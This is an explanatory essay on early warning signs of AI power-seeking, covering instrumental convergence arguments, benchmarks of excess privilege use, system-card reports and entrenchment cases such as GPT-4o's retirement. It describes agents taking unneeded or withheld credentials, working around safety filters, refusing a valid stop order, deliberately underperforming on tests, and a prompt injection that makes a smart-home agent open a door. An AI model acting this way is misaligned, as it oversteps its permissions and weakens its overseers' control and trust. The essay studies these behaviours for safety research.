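# Early signs of AI power-seeking: extra permissions, entrenchment and hidden capabilities

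## What power-seeking means, and the case for testing small signs of it

In AI safety, power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system acquires resources or access, evades oversight or resists shutdown beyond what its assigned task needs. It ranges from small breaches that an administrator might find in a log to a system taking lasting control away from the people who built it, the outcome that worries researchers most. Several research groups now test AI models for small breaches, partly in the hope of learning something about the most serious kind of power-seeking.

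Suppose someone asks an AI system in charge of a Linux server to create an account called "auditor" that can read the log files but change nothing. The system creates the account, but it also edits the file that lists who may act as administrator and grants itself full rights with no password. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gives this as a hypothetical example of what its test should catch. Now suppose a far more capable system has copied itself onto machines its developers do not control, earns its own money, and no one can switch it off any more. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance that power-seeking AI would destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2070 at about 5%. A year later he raised the figure to more than 10%.

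In both cases the system ends up with more control than anyone gave it, and the extra control is useful for whatever it does next. That is only a weak connection. A burglar and a child who takes a second biscuit also both end up with more than anyone gave them, but nobody predicts from the biscuit that the child will become a burglar. The auditor account is worth studying only if whatever produces it could also produce the takeover.

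### The terms

An *agent* is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps towards a goal. An agent is *misaligned* when it acts on aims that its developers and users did not intend. Plenty of misalignment has nothing to do with power. For example, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that do sloppy work and then oversell it. That is a nuisance, and possibly an expensive one, but it gives the model no more access than it had before.

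Carlsmith treats power-seeking separately because it works against correction. A system that does not seek power can still do great harm, but only with the power it already has, and it will not resist people who try to stop it. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown spreads, but it does not try to outwit the clean-up crew, whereas a capable power-seeking agent would.

For testing, Azarm and colleagues adopt a definition close to the one above. They work out the minimum access a task requires, then measure how far the agent goes past it. The same act can therefore be innocent in one task and a breach in another, since an agent that has to install software may well need administrator rights. The definition concerns only conduct, so an agent that misread its instructions, or copied a line common in setup scripts, would meet it as fully as an agent with a plan. It also doesn't require deceit,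 since an agent can overreach openly in the belief that it is serving the goal.

Researchers also separate *capability*, what a model can do, from *propensity*, what it tends to do when it has a choice. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) bases its proposal on this distinction, testing whether a model could cause extreme harm and then whether it is inclined to. Almost any current agent with the right permissions could edit the administrators' file. Testing whether it would do so unasked is harder, because the test can't simply tell the model to try, as a capability test can. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that if a model acquires resources or disables oversight when prompted, we learn that it can, but not what it would choose if it had an ordinary, permitted alternative.

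### Why different goals lead to the same means

The idea that AI systems might seek power without anyone asking them to is older than the present models. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on that paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to take other people's.

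*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*, and its standard formulation. Some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across many different goals and circumstances. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. He thought the word "drive" was misleading. Few people feel a drive to file a tax return, but most people file one because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

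*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a small, tame example of agents seeking control. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, simple agents played hide-and-seek and were rewarded only for hiding or for finding one another. The hiders learned to grab movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over them. The agents earned no reward for controlling objects, but learned to do so because it helped them in the game. The experiment illustrates how control can be useful, but it doesn't test whether an agent will overstep a limit to get it, because no rule forbade using the blocks.

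Philosophers have challenged the argument at that gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that Bostrom's formula seems to treat as one. The first is that power would help an agent achieve its goals. The second is that the agent will pursue power, which doesn't follow from the first because agents have several goals, some of which conflict with seizing power. Thorstad would find the proceeds of a bank robbery useful, for example, but would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it. The third, much stronger claim is that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not establish this third claim, on which the fear of takeover depends.

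Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He imagines drawing an agent's goals at random, with no outcome favoured, and counts a means as convergent if the agent would more likely than not pursue it. Power meets this definition, so he finds "an element of truth" in the instrumental convergence thesis. But he also proves that no convergent means can rank every pair of options an agent might face. Whether an agent should choose more running time or wider network access, for instance, may depend entirely on its goals. He argues that the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, it is least useful for predicting the modest choices that a test can safely offer.

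### When seeking power would pay

An incentive to seek power is therefore not enough to predict that an agent will seek it. Carlsmith thought his earlier treatment of this point was too vague, and in a 2025 essay he set out three groups of conditions.

The first group of conditions concerns agency. The agent must make plans, act on them and stick to them long enough to carry them out, and some of the plans it considers must involve gaining power illicitly. The second group concerns motives. The agent must care about results in the world over a period long enough to gain the power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task gains little from breaking into a data centre. Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to produce agents that meet most of these conditions, since companies want agents that can finish a week-long project or help run a firm, though he notes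 that many useful tasks are too short for an agent to benefit from gaining much power.

The third group concerns incentives, and here he is much less sure. What counts is whether the best illicit option beats the best honest one, all things considered. He explains it with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of success. Success means about $10 million and a life on the run; failure may mean prison. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how content she is with her job. Carlsmith sets this out in words and diagrams, but it amounts to an inequality. She steals if

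$$p\,S + (1-p)\,F > N$$

where *p* is her estimate of the chance of success, *S* is the value to her of succeeding (less whatever she dislikes about the means), *F* is the value of trying and failing, and *N* is the value of carrying on as before. At even odds, success has to improve on her present life by more than failure would worsen it.

The two opening cases differ sharply in these terms. For the agent with the auditor account, *p* is close to one, because it already has the means to edit the file. Failure would matter little, since somebody would just notice the extra line and delete it. The gain is also small, perhaps a few saved steps in later tasks, so even a mild reluctance to exceed its instructions should be enough to stop it. An attempt to take control from the developers might bring an enormous gain, but for a weak system it would almost certainly fail, and failure could mean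 retraining or deletion. An agent whose motives never changed could therefore commit the small breach and not attempt the large one for years. Carlsmith adds that if a system ever became able to take over easily and by many routes, fear of failure would no longer deter it, it could choose a route its scruples allowed, and a slight preference for the result would be enough to motivate it.

A small breach can also come from an agent that meets none of his conditions, since it requires no long-term aim and little planning. Alex Turner, who has also worked on formal theorems about power-seeking, suggests in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* that trained agents might come to prefer power for its own sake, on top of any instrumental reason. Training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and many tasks go better with more resources, so the agent may form a habit of taking more resources and keep it even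 where it serves no purpose. Such an agent would repeatedly overreach in small ways without scheming. Whether the habit would become dangerous as the agent became more capable is a separate question from whether a scheming agent would wait for a better opportunity.

### The argument for testing now

A *precursor* is a small, testable behaviour that researchers think shares a cause with a later, much more harmful one. The candidates here are an AI gaining more access than its task needs, becoming hard to remove, and hiding what it can do.

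Several researchers have proposed looking for such signs early. Beth Barnes, then at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, described tests of capability, meaning whether leading models could gain resources and evade human oversight on their own. The centre wanted these tests done before developers released or enlarged the models. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also called for tests of propensity, including whether models tend to seek power or resist shutdown. They advised developers to study weaker models for early warning signs before training a stronger one. By 2025 the phrase "early warning signs" had reached a wider public in *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Its examples included a model that tried to edit the code limiting its running time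 and models that underperformed on purpose, but it called the evidence "far from conclusive".

None of them sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it has four premises.

1. Extra access, continued operation and hidden ability already help agents with ordinary tasks. This is false if agents that stay within their permissions, accept replacement and show their full ability do just as well.
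2. Tests can detect the resulting behaviour safely. This is false if agents behave differently whenever they recognise a test, or if the tests themselves harm outsiders.
3. The small cases and the large case share a cause. This is false if the small ones come from confusion or from narrow habits that would never extend to taking control from people.
4. The large case may give no usable warning. This is false if a dangerous system would first make visible attempts that fail, and that people survive and act on.

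The conclusion is that people should test for the small cases now, while mistakes are cheap.

It is easy to see, in principle, how all three behaviours could be useful to a model. Hiding an ability is the least obvious case, but TIME's *New Tests Reveal AI Capacity for Deception* described a test that shows how it could help. Apollo Research, a firm that evaluates AI models, gave models the goal of advancing mathematical research, then set them a simple maths test. It also left files from which the models could learn that a score above 50% would lead their developers to remove their mathematical ability. Deliberately scoring poorly would therefore serve the goal, because the models would keep the ability they needed to pursue it.

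Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues provide better evidence, because their tests resemble office work. They gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent has to stop a cloud service from slowing down for lack of money. It can either request an extension or move credits out of another team's budget without approval. In another, it can submit a computing job through a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it. Across 1,680 runs, the models took a shortcut 86 times, or 5.1%. This count includes runs from two of the eight test conditions, in which the rules allowed the shortcut. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut would finish the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points over the matched baseline. Telling the models that success was critical produced no comparable rise.

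So the models overstepped mainly when the limit kept them from finishing the task, much as the first premise predicts. The result also supports the claim that researchers can measure these tendencies in low-stakes tests with little prompting. It does not show a general desire for power, because two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases, three of the seven jobs accounted for 85%, and the researchers label the action without claiming to know its cause.

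The safety of these tests is more doubtful than it seemed when most of them ran in sealed environments. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the usual method: researchers give a model a goal and some tools, then introduce a conflicting instruction, a threat of shutdown or a chance to escape oversight, and watch how it responds. This is harmless as long as the model can't act outside the test environment. In 2026 Scientific American reported on testing failures that had reached the public, and noted that stronger test environments could prevent a repeat.

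The remaining two premises are in tension. If the same disposition produces both small and large breaches, a small breach is a warning. But a system shrewd enough to behave well until it can win, which researchers call a treacherous turn, would presumably also leave the administrators' file alone while anyone is watching. The argument therefore depends on there being a period in which models already have the disposition but cannot yet hide it well. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar reason for starting research against scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended aims. In a post that TIME quoted, he called it sensible to begin before AI reaches levels at which such behaviour "could be harder to detect", though he said the scale of the problem was uncertain. That period may already be ending. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their office jobs to look ordinary because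 leading models can reason about whether they are in a test, and sometimes act differently when they do.

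## Gaining more access than the task needs

Taking extra access is the easiest of the three candidate precursors to define, because computer security has had terms for it for decades. *Least privilege* is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. *Privilege escalation* means gaining more access than one was granted. It can be horizontal, as when a Linux user exploits a bug to read a colleague's files, or vertical, as when the user becomes the administrator.

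An agent can violate least privilege without escalating its privileges if people gave it more access than its task needs. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an audit of an agent that helped a financial firm verify its customers' identities. The complaint was that nobody had justified the agent's access to tools that no individual case required, not that it had misused any. This is a fault in how people set up the agent and isn't evidence of the agent's own tendencies. Excess access is a precursor to power-seeking only if the agent takes it, or chooses it when less would do.

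### Tricked, unprompted, or one step at a time

Most security research on agents concerns attackers who trick them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a smart home. Guests may leave messages, but only the owner may have the front door opened. The researchers took the owner's harmless request to read out guests' messages and appended a guest's instruction to ignore everything else and open the door. This is a *prompt injection*, text that an attacker plants for the model to treat as a command. The attack remained practical even against a model trained to resist such commands. The agent uses access that the guest never had, but it does so entirely for the guest's purpose.

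Ji and colleagues limit the scope of their defence by assuming that "agents do not escalate privileges unless prompted by external adversarial input". That assumption is in dispute here, because if it held, there would be no unprompted overreach to test for. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes a permission system for agents, makes the opposite assumption. It treats the agent itself as untrusted, since an agent asked to find a good flight might also buy it.

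*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks with no attacker involved. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any one of them could complete it, so the models never needed a broad tool. Six of the models still used one in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so most often, in 65% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

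Much of this happened after narrow tools failed. The researchers made these tools return temporary errors, such as a dropped connection, that had nothing to do with permissions. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. Many human administrators would also use a more powerful tool by then. The choice counted as a mistake only because a third narrow tool was still untried.

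The models also had permission to use all six tools. The result is therefore good evidence that models will use more access than they need without being prompted, but weaker evidence that they will seek access they haven't been given without being prompted. It is enough to make the assumption of Ji and colleagues unsafe to rely on.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary safety training reduces the use of unnecessarily broad tools. Training two small models to refuse harmful requests cut their scores on a test of harmful behaviour from 67% to 11% and from 42% to 7%. But their use of unnecessarily broad tools fell only from 69% to 63% in one model and rose from 50% to 61% in the other. Training aimed specifically at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%. At least in small models, refusing harmful requests and avoiding unnecessarily broad tools seem to be separate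 behaviours.

An agent can also gain access that nobody approved through a series of approved steps. Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that authorised actions can combine to cause harm even when no single action is harmful. Phones had this problem before agents did. One app may have permission to read a user's email credentials and another to use the internet, and together they can send the credentials to a stranger.

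*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports another case that involved no attacker, in which agents operating phones systematically granted permissions their tasks did not need by tapping "allow" on ordinary pop-ups. Each tap is trivial and responds to a prompt. The excess becomes visible only when someone adds up the permissions at the end, so a test that judges one action at a time can miss it.

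### Access acquired minus access needed

Access is a collection of rights, so the gap that Azarm and colleagues measure is a difference between two sets:

$$E = A \setminus N$$

*A* is the set of all rights the agent acquires or grants during the task, *N* is the smallest set that would have been enough for the task, and *E* is the set of rights in *A* but not in *N*.

For the auditor task, *N* contains the new account and its permission to read the logs. It also contains administrator rights for the agent while it does the job, because an ordinary user can't create accounts. If the agent also makes itself a permanent administrator, only the permanent rights are excess, because *N* covers the account, the reading permission and the temporary rights. If the agent had instead let the auditor read every file on the machine, the auditor would hold the excess access, but the agent would still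 have caused it.

The example shows that a description of an agent's access rights has to include how long they last. An agent with temporary administrator rights gains access by making itself a permanent administrator, even though its current rights stay the same.

The measure is hard to apply for two reasons. Somebody has to decide what *N* is, and Ji and colleagues, whose definition also rests on a minimal set, concede that it is often unknown in advance. The subtraction also produces a list that does not show how serious each item is, so reading one extra file counts the same as taking over the machine. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) addresses this second problem by scoring risk along six dimensions. It gives each task an allowance of sufficient authority and penalises the agent in training only for going beyond it. Most tests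 only count how often there is any excess.

### The SysAdmin benchmark

The SysAdmin benchmark, released in July 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to apply this measure to an agent at work. It put seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in charge of an isolated Linux machine. In each run, a model did ten maintenance, configuration and security jobs in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per job. It could see the names of upcoming jobs and received test results along the way. At every turn it had to give a command and its reasons. Azarm and colleagues chose jobs that a model could complete within its limits, but where overstepping them might look useful.

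They varied two things. Some models read that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests. Some read that people would review their work for shortcuts. Combining the two gave four conditions, and ten runs of each model in each condition came to 2,800 tasks. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged every task on five dimensions:

- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown;
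- increased autonomy, which includes taking unneeded privileges;
- resource acquisition, such as hoarding computing power or data;
- environment modification, meaning unauthorised changes to the system or a stretched reading of the task;
- strategic concealment, such as tampering with logs.

The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. They fell across the conditions as follows, with the counts worked out from the published rates.

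| | No notice of review | Notice of review |
|---|---|---|
| **No threat of termination** | 2.00% (14 of 700) | 2.14% (15 of 700) |
| **Threat of termination** | 1.00% (7 of 700) | 2.14% (15 of 700) |

The threat on its own halved the rate, though it should have raised it if these models sought power to survive. But the difference is seven tasks, which is too few to support a conclusion.

Two human annotators then reviewed the 51 flagged tasks and agreed with the judge on 40. To correct for the false alarms, Azarm and colleagues used the formula

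$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where *p̂* is the share of tasks flagged, *q*₀ is the share of innocent tasks that the judge correctly passes, and *q*₁ is the share of real cases that it catches. They put *q*₀ at 0.996 and *q*₁ at 1. Across all models this turns 1.82% into 1.43%, which is simply the 40 confirmed cases divided by 2,800. For single models the corrected rates ran from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other five lay between 0.28% and 1.54%.

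A *q*₁ of 1 means that the judge missed nothing, which is mostly an assumption. The annotators checked 51 of the tasks that the judge had passed, found nothing wrong, looked at some more, and then treated the judge as correct on all 2,749. Fifty-one clean checks alone cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level, that the judge missed something in almost 6% of the tasks it passed. That is about 160 tasks, four times the number confirmed. The further checks lower this limit, but not to zero.

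The researchers ran a *positive control*, a trial in which the behaviour is certain to occur. They explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, widen its remit and carry on despite signals to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that the judge can recognise power-seeking when a model is told to seek power. Such cases are presumably the easiest to see, though, and quiet overreach during a legitimate task is harder to spot.

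Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate in the study, at 6% of 400 tasks before correction, or about 24 of the 51 flags, but this probably has little to do with power-seeking. The model tended to finish a job, see the next one's name in the queue, guess what the job involved and start on it. In one run it completed a log summary in its second turn, then installed software and wrote a script for a data-processing job that it had made up. Azarm and colleagues call this hallucination and say that the Gemini scores would have been lower if they had counted it separately. Unassigned work is still a problem for the server's owner, but Gemini did it because it was confused about its instructions.

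The scores by dimension show the same pattern. Environment modification, where the judge filed these invented jobs, had the highest average score, at 2.38%. Increased autonomy, the dimension closest to the auditor example, averaged 0.27%. However, early versions of the judge flagged too much, so the researchers tuned it to ignore unneeded use of *sudo*, the Linux command for acting as administrator, wherever this was standard practice. Yet the transcripts showed models opening remote login to the administrator account, setting administrator passwords and giving restricted users fuller access. SysAdmin is therefore weakest at measuring the behaviour this precursor describes, and its rates are best read as a lower bound.

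The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, against 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. When runs of the same task were compared, the odds of a flag still rose by about a fifth with each additional turn, so the pattern isn't only due to some tasks being both difficult and tempting. This would fit the results of Yang and colleagues, and those of the Instrumental Choices benchmark, where models overstepped more when the permitted route was blocked. But among individual models the pattern was clear only in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and Gemini may have taken more turns because it was doing a second job it had invented.

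#### Refusing a valid order to stop

None of these rates include the most striking result, which came from some runs in which the researchers sent a security alert telling the model to abandon its task. The alert was genuine under the model's original instructions because it carried the code they specified, ALPHA-7.

GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. It called the request unverified and once asked for a signed message, which the set-up did not include. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts as attempts to manipulate it. It reasoned that a real alert would have been a system message, not a user message, and that somebody must have stolen the code. However, the researchers could not send Claude models system messages mid-conversation. Grok 4 interpreted the alerts as attempts to break its safety rules, and did so twice as often when it was also threatened with termination.

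Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals as resistance to goal modification and left them out of the power-seeking rates. But their definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight and resisting termination, so it would be fair to include the refusals. Doing so would make the finding of "minimal" power-seeking hard to defend for three of the seven models.

A more innocent explanation is that developers train models to distrust urgent messages that arrive mid-task and claim special authority, because prompt injections look like that. The smart-home agent would have done better with more of this suspicion. The reasons GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave are at least as consistent with guarding against an impostor as with guarding their own position. Under either explanation, the result is the same for the person trying to stop the agent, and the valid code did not help.

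### What Anthropic found in its own models

SysAdmin limits each task to 25 turns on an isolated machine. Developers see their models work for longer and with access to real systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is unusually frank about what the company saw. A system card is the safety report a developer issues with a model. Anthropic gave this model only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

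The severe cases all involved earlier versions of the model, which staff and some outside testers used before Anthropic had applied its most effective corrective training. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model replied that it lacked the credentials to sign. The user answered, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the machine for credentials, and finally tried to take them from the program that was supervising it. In other sessions, early versions obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including those for messaging services, code storage and Anthropic's own systems. They also edited files without permission. Occasionally they worked around an obstacle despite warnings from the surrounding software not to. In a few cases they also tried to hide what they had done.

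In another early session, a safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous permission setting to a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, but then drafted a way around it. The filter blocked that too, and the model wrote the script without the setting.

The final model behaved better than earlier versions. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all from earlier versions, and saw no misbehaviour as severe in the final one. The final model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake, and staff most often complained that it kept pushing at a task when it should have waited for a person. Monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of individual responses. It found that the model launched helper agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended at a similarly low rate. Both figures cover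 early and final versions together. They can't be compared with SysAdmin's 1.4% of tasks, because one task may take dozens of responses and the monitor counts only what it detects.

The circumstances of the attempts are more informative than their rate. Attempts were most common when the model lacked the access its task required, or when a bug or an outage blocked it. Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the model was trying to finish users' tasks by unwanted means and had no separate goal. These cases are consistent with that. In the signing case, for example, the model looked for credentials only after the user had insisted that the job was possible. Such behavior is also to be expected if access is useful for almost any goal, including pleasing a user.

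Testing before release can miss such behaviour. Before releasing the model to its own staff, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, which found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The worst behaviour appeared later, during monitored everyday use. Anthropic says this is partly because long working sessions are hard to imitate in a test, and SysAdmin has the same limitation.

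The problem persists in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, again reports attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions, about the same rate as for Claude Mythos 5, released in June. In one case, an intermediate version accidentally lost its login to a service, tried common passwords, and eventually found another way in that somebody had left open. In a simulated test, the finished model was reminded that it needed fresh confirmation from the user before deleting anything. It treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as confirmation and deleted 120 jobs.

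Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports the same stretching of permissions. Monitoring caught the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks, "sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized". Very rarely, it launched helper agents with permission checks turned off. The rate was again under 0.01%. All three cards give only this upper limit, so they can't show whether the behaviour is becoming rarer. An outside tester also caught the model reading files outside its sandbox, the sealed area it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

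One cause, according to the September card, was that some computer-use exercises in training had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials. Related cheating then spread to exercises outside the training set. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from future training. A model can therefore learn to take access it was not given through ordinary training, without any plan to accumulate power.

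### When broad rights are normal practice

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's web servers starts every session by switching to full administrator rights, as many human administrators do. Today it only needs to restart one service, and an available narrower permission would be enough. Has it gained more access than the task needs?

Subtracting the access the task needs from the access the agent took plainly leaves an excess. The SysAdmin judge would probably not flag it, because the researchers taught the judge to ignore this kind of routine excess. They had a good reason, since a test that flags every administrator who types *sudo* out of habit will make the auditor case hard to find among hundreds of trivial ones. But if normal practice sets the baseline, an agent can take whatever access its predecessors carelessly took, and the measured excess will be zero.

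*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of least privilege for each task to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Companies settled for giving people rights by role, because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions each task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for limiting an agent's access to its current task and requiring explicit authorisation for anything more. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), developers still tend to hand over broad credentials at the start, because agents are valuable for their flexibility.

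The definition should count the web-server agent's habit as excess, and a good test should record separately whether the agent went beyond the access it was granted and whether the extra access outlasted the job. The web-server agent had permission to act as administrator and gave up those rights when the session ended. The agent with the auditor account created a permanent right that nobody had offered it. Only the second case is much use as a possible precursor of power-seeking, because imitation of human administrators fully explains the first. SysAdmin suggests counting routine excess as an upper bound in future, which would let readers see both figures.

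Routine excess access is still worth removing. As *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out, an attacker who plants an instruction can use any authority the agent has but does not need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that was never put into the system, however capable the agent becomes. That is true only if the credential is actually absent. Early versions of Mythos Preview found credentials that Anthropic had withheld from them but that were still within reach. Software that tightens permissions by estimating what a task needs will also sometimes allow too little, and an agent without the access to finish its job is the most likely to look for more.

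## Becoming hard to remove

Suppose the agent in the auditor example has made itself a permanent administrator, and its owner then switches to a rival product. Cancelling the contract doesn't fully remove the old agent, because its administrator account stays on the server until somebody finds and deletes it.

*Entrenchment* means that a system becomes hard to remove, replace or correct, whether or not it aims to. The simplest case is a forgotten account. A system can also become entrenched because nobody else can maintain what it built, because its users are fond of it, or because it shapes later systems.

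| Route | Example | What a test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical persistence** | An account or scheduled job that outlives the task | What still runs or grants access after the agent has gone, and how long an administrator needs to find it |
| **Operational dependence** | Code that only the agent can maintain | The cost and time of handing over the work, before and after the agent's involvement |
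| **Attachment** | Users who object to a replacement | How many users resist the change, and whether the system encouraged them |
| **Influence over successors** | A model that grades training data for the next one | Whether its grades change when they affect later models |

Testers can check for technical persistence with mostly existing methods, by removing the agent and then measuring excess access as before. The SysAdmin transcripts already contain possible examples, such as models that opened remote login to the administrator account. The other ways an agent can become hard to remove are more difficult to test for because the agent can use them without breaking any rule.

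### The cost of a replacement

Let *C*₀ be the cost of replacing an agent when it starts a job, and *C*₁ the cost after it has worked there for six months. The difference isn't all the agent's doing, since any worker picks up knowledge that a newcomer lacks. A fair test would subtract the same rise for a competent person, or a different agent, in the same job:

$$D = (C_1 - C_0)_{\text{agent}} - (C_1 - C_0)_{\text{comparison}}$$

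A company could measure *C* in hours by timing newcomers as they make the same change to the software at both dates. If *D* is well above zero, the agent's work is harder to take over than ordinary work.

No published study seems to have measured this for an autonomous agent. The closest experiment is *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), which had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with an AI assistant and others without one. New developers then extended that code without AI. They took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the original developer had used AI. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment ran in late 2024, before coding agents were common. A person had worked on every piece of code and presumably understood it, which may not be true when an agent writes a whole system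 overnight.

In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a larger study with agents. Three models will fix old faults in established open-source projects, and the researchers will compare these fixes with the ones human developers made at the time. They have no results yet, but they expect the agents' code to build up more *technical debt*, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. Even if they are right, messy code is a burden to everyone who works on it, including the agent, so it entrenches the agent only if people and other models find it harder to work with than the agent does.

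*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) uses the term *software production lock-in* for cases where an organisation fits its tools, tests and staff skills to one AI model. The organisation could then struggle to produce the next version of its software without that model, even if the existing code is easy to read.

Studies of people who lose AI help have mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants worked on 12 fraction problems with AI and then continued without it. They solved fewer of the later problems than people who had never had help, and skipped more of them. But *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found no reliable gain or loss in a board game. Players with AI help averaged 27 of 64 discs at the end of the game, against 22 for players without it, but the two groups performed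 about equally once the help stopped. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study of Italy's ChatGPT ban that found no significant overall change in developers' output over a short period.

All three concern dependence on AI help in general. A developer who can't work without an assistant may still be able to switch to a different one in an afternoon, so this kind of dependence doesn't make any particular system hard to remove.

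### The retirement of GPT-4o

Users can, by contrast, become attached to one particular model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users complained, but their anger may not all have been about GPT-4o. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) blamed the component that chose a model for each query. On 12 August the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the old model's return (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025). All paying users got it back as a default option, whereas until then they had needed to switch on a setting for older models (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*). Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

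On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. By the time of the notice, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It left ChatGPT on 13 February, though developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface (OpenAI, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions before it was removed.

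OpenAI had full technical control over GPT-4o but took about six months to retire it from its own product. It retired other models on the same day, but thought only GPT-4o deserved "special context". GPT-4o also influenced its successors. According to OpenAI, feedback from GPT-4o users directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

This clearly meets the definition of entrenchment, but it is a very weak sign of power-seeking. Nothing in the public account suggests that GPT-4o tried to stay or knew that OpenAI meant to retire it. People liked a warm model, and a developer that trains models partly on what people like will tend to produce warm ones. People would become attached to them even if no model had ever represented its own survival as a goal.

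It would be different if a model had urged its users to protest. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) includes a relevant test of ten models in conversations with adults and with teenagers. It checks whether a model claims to be permanent, encourages the user to come back or undermines the user's other relationships. The test can detect a model inviting attachment, but it can't measure how attached users become. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes to measure this by tracking users' distress when an agent is unavailable and whether they try less often to do things on their own. A study that combined both approaches would come close to separating attachment that a system encourages from attachment that people form by themselves.

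### Power granted and power sought

OpenAI put GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users became loyal to it. Whether power given by people can count as power sought depends on how the recipient obtained it.

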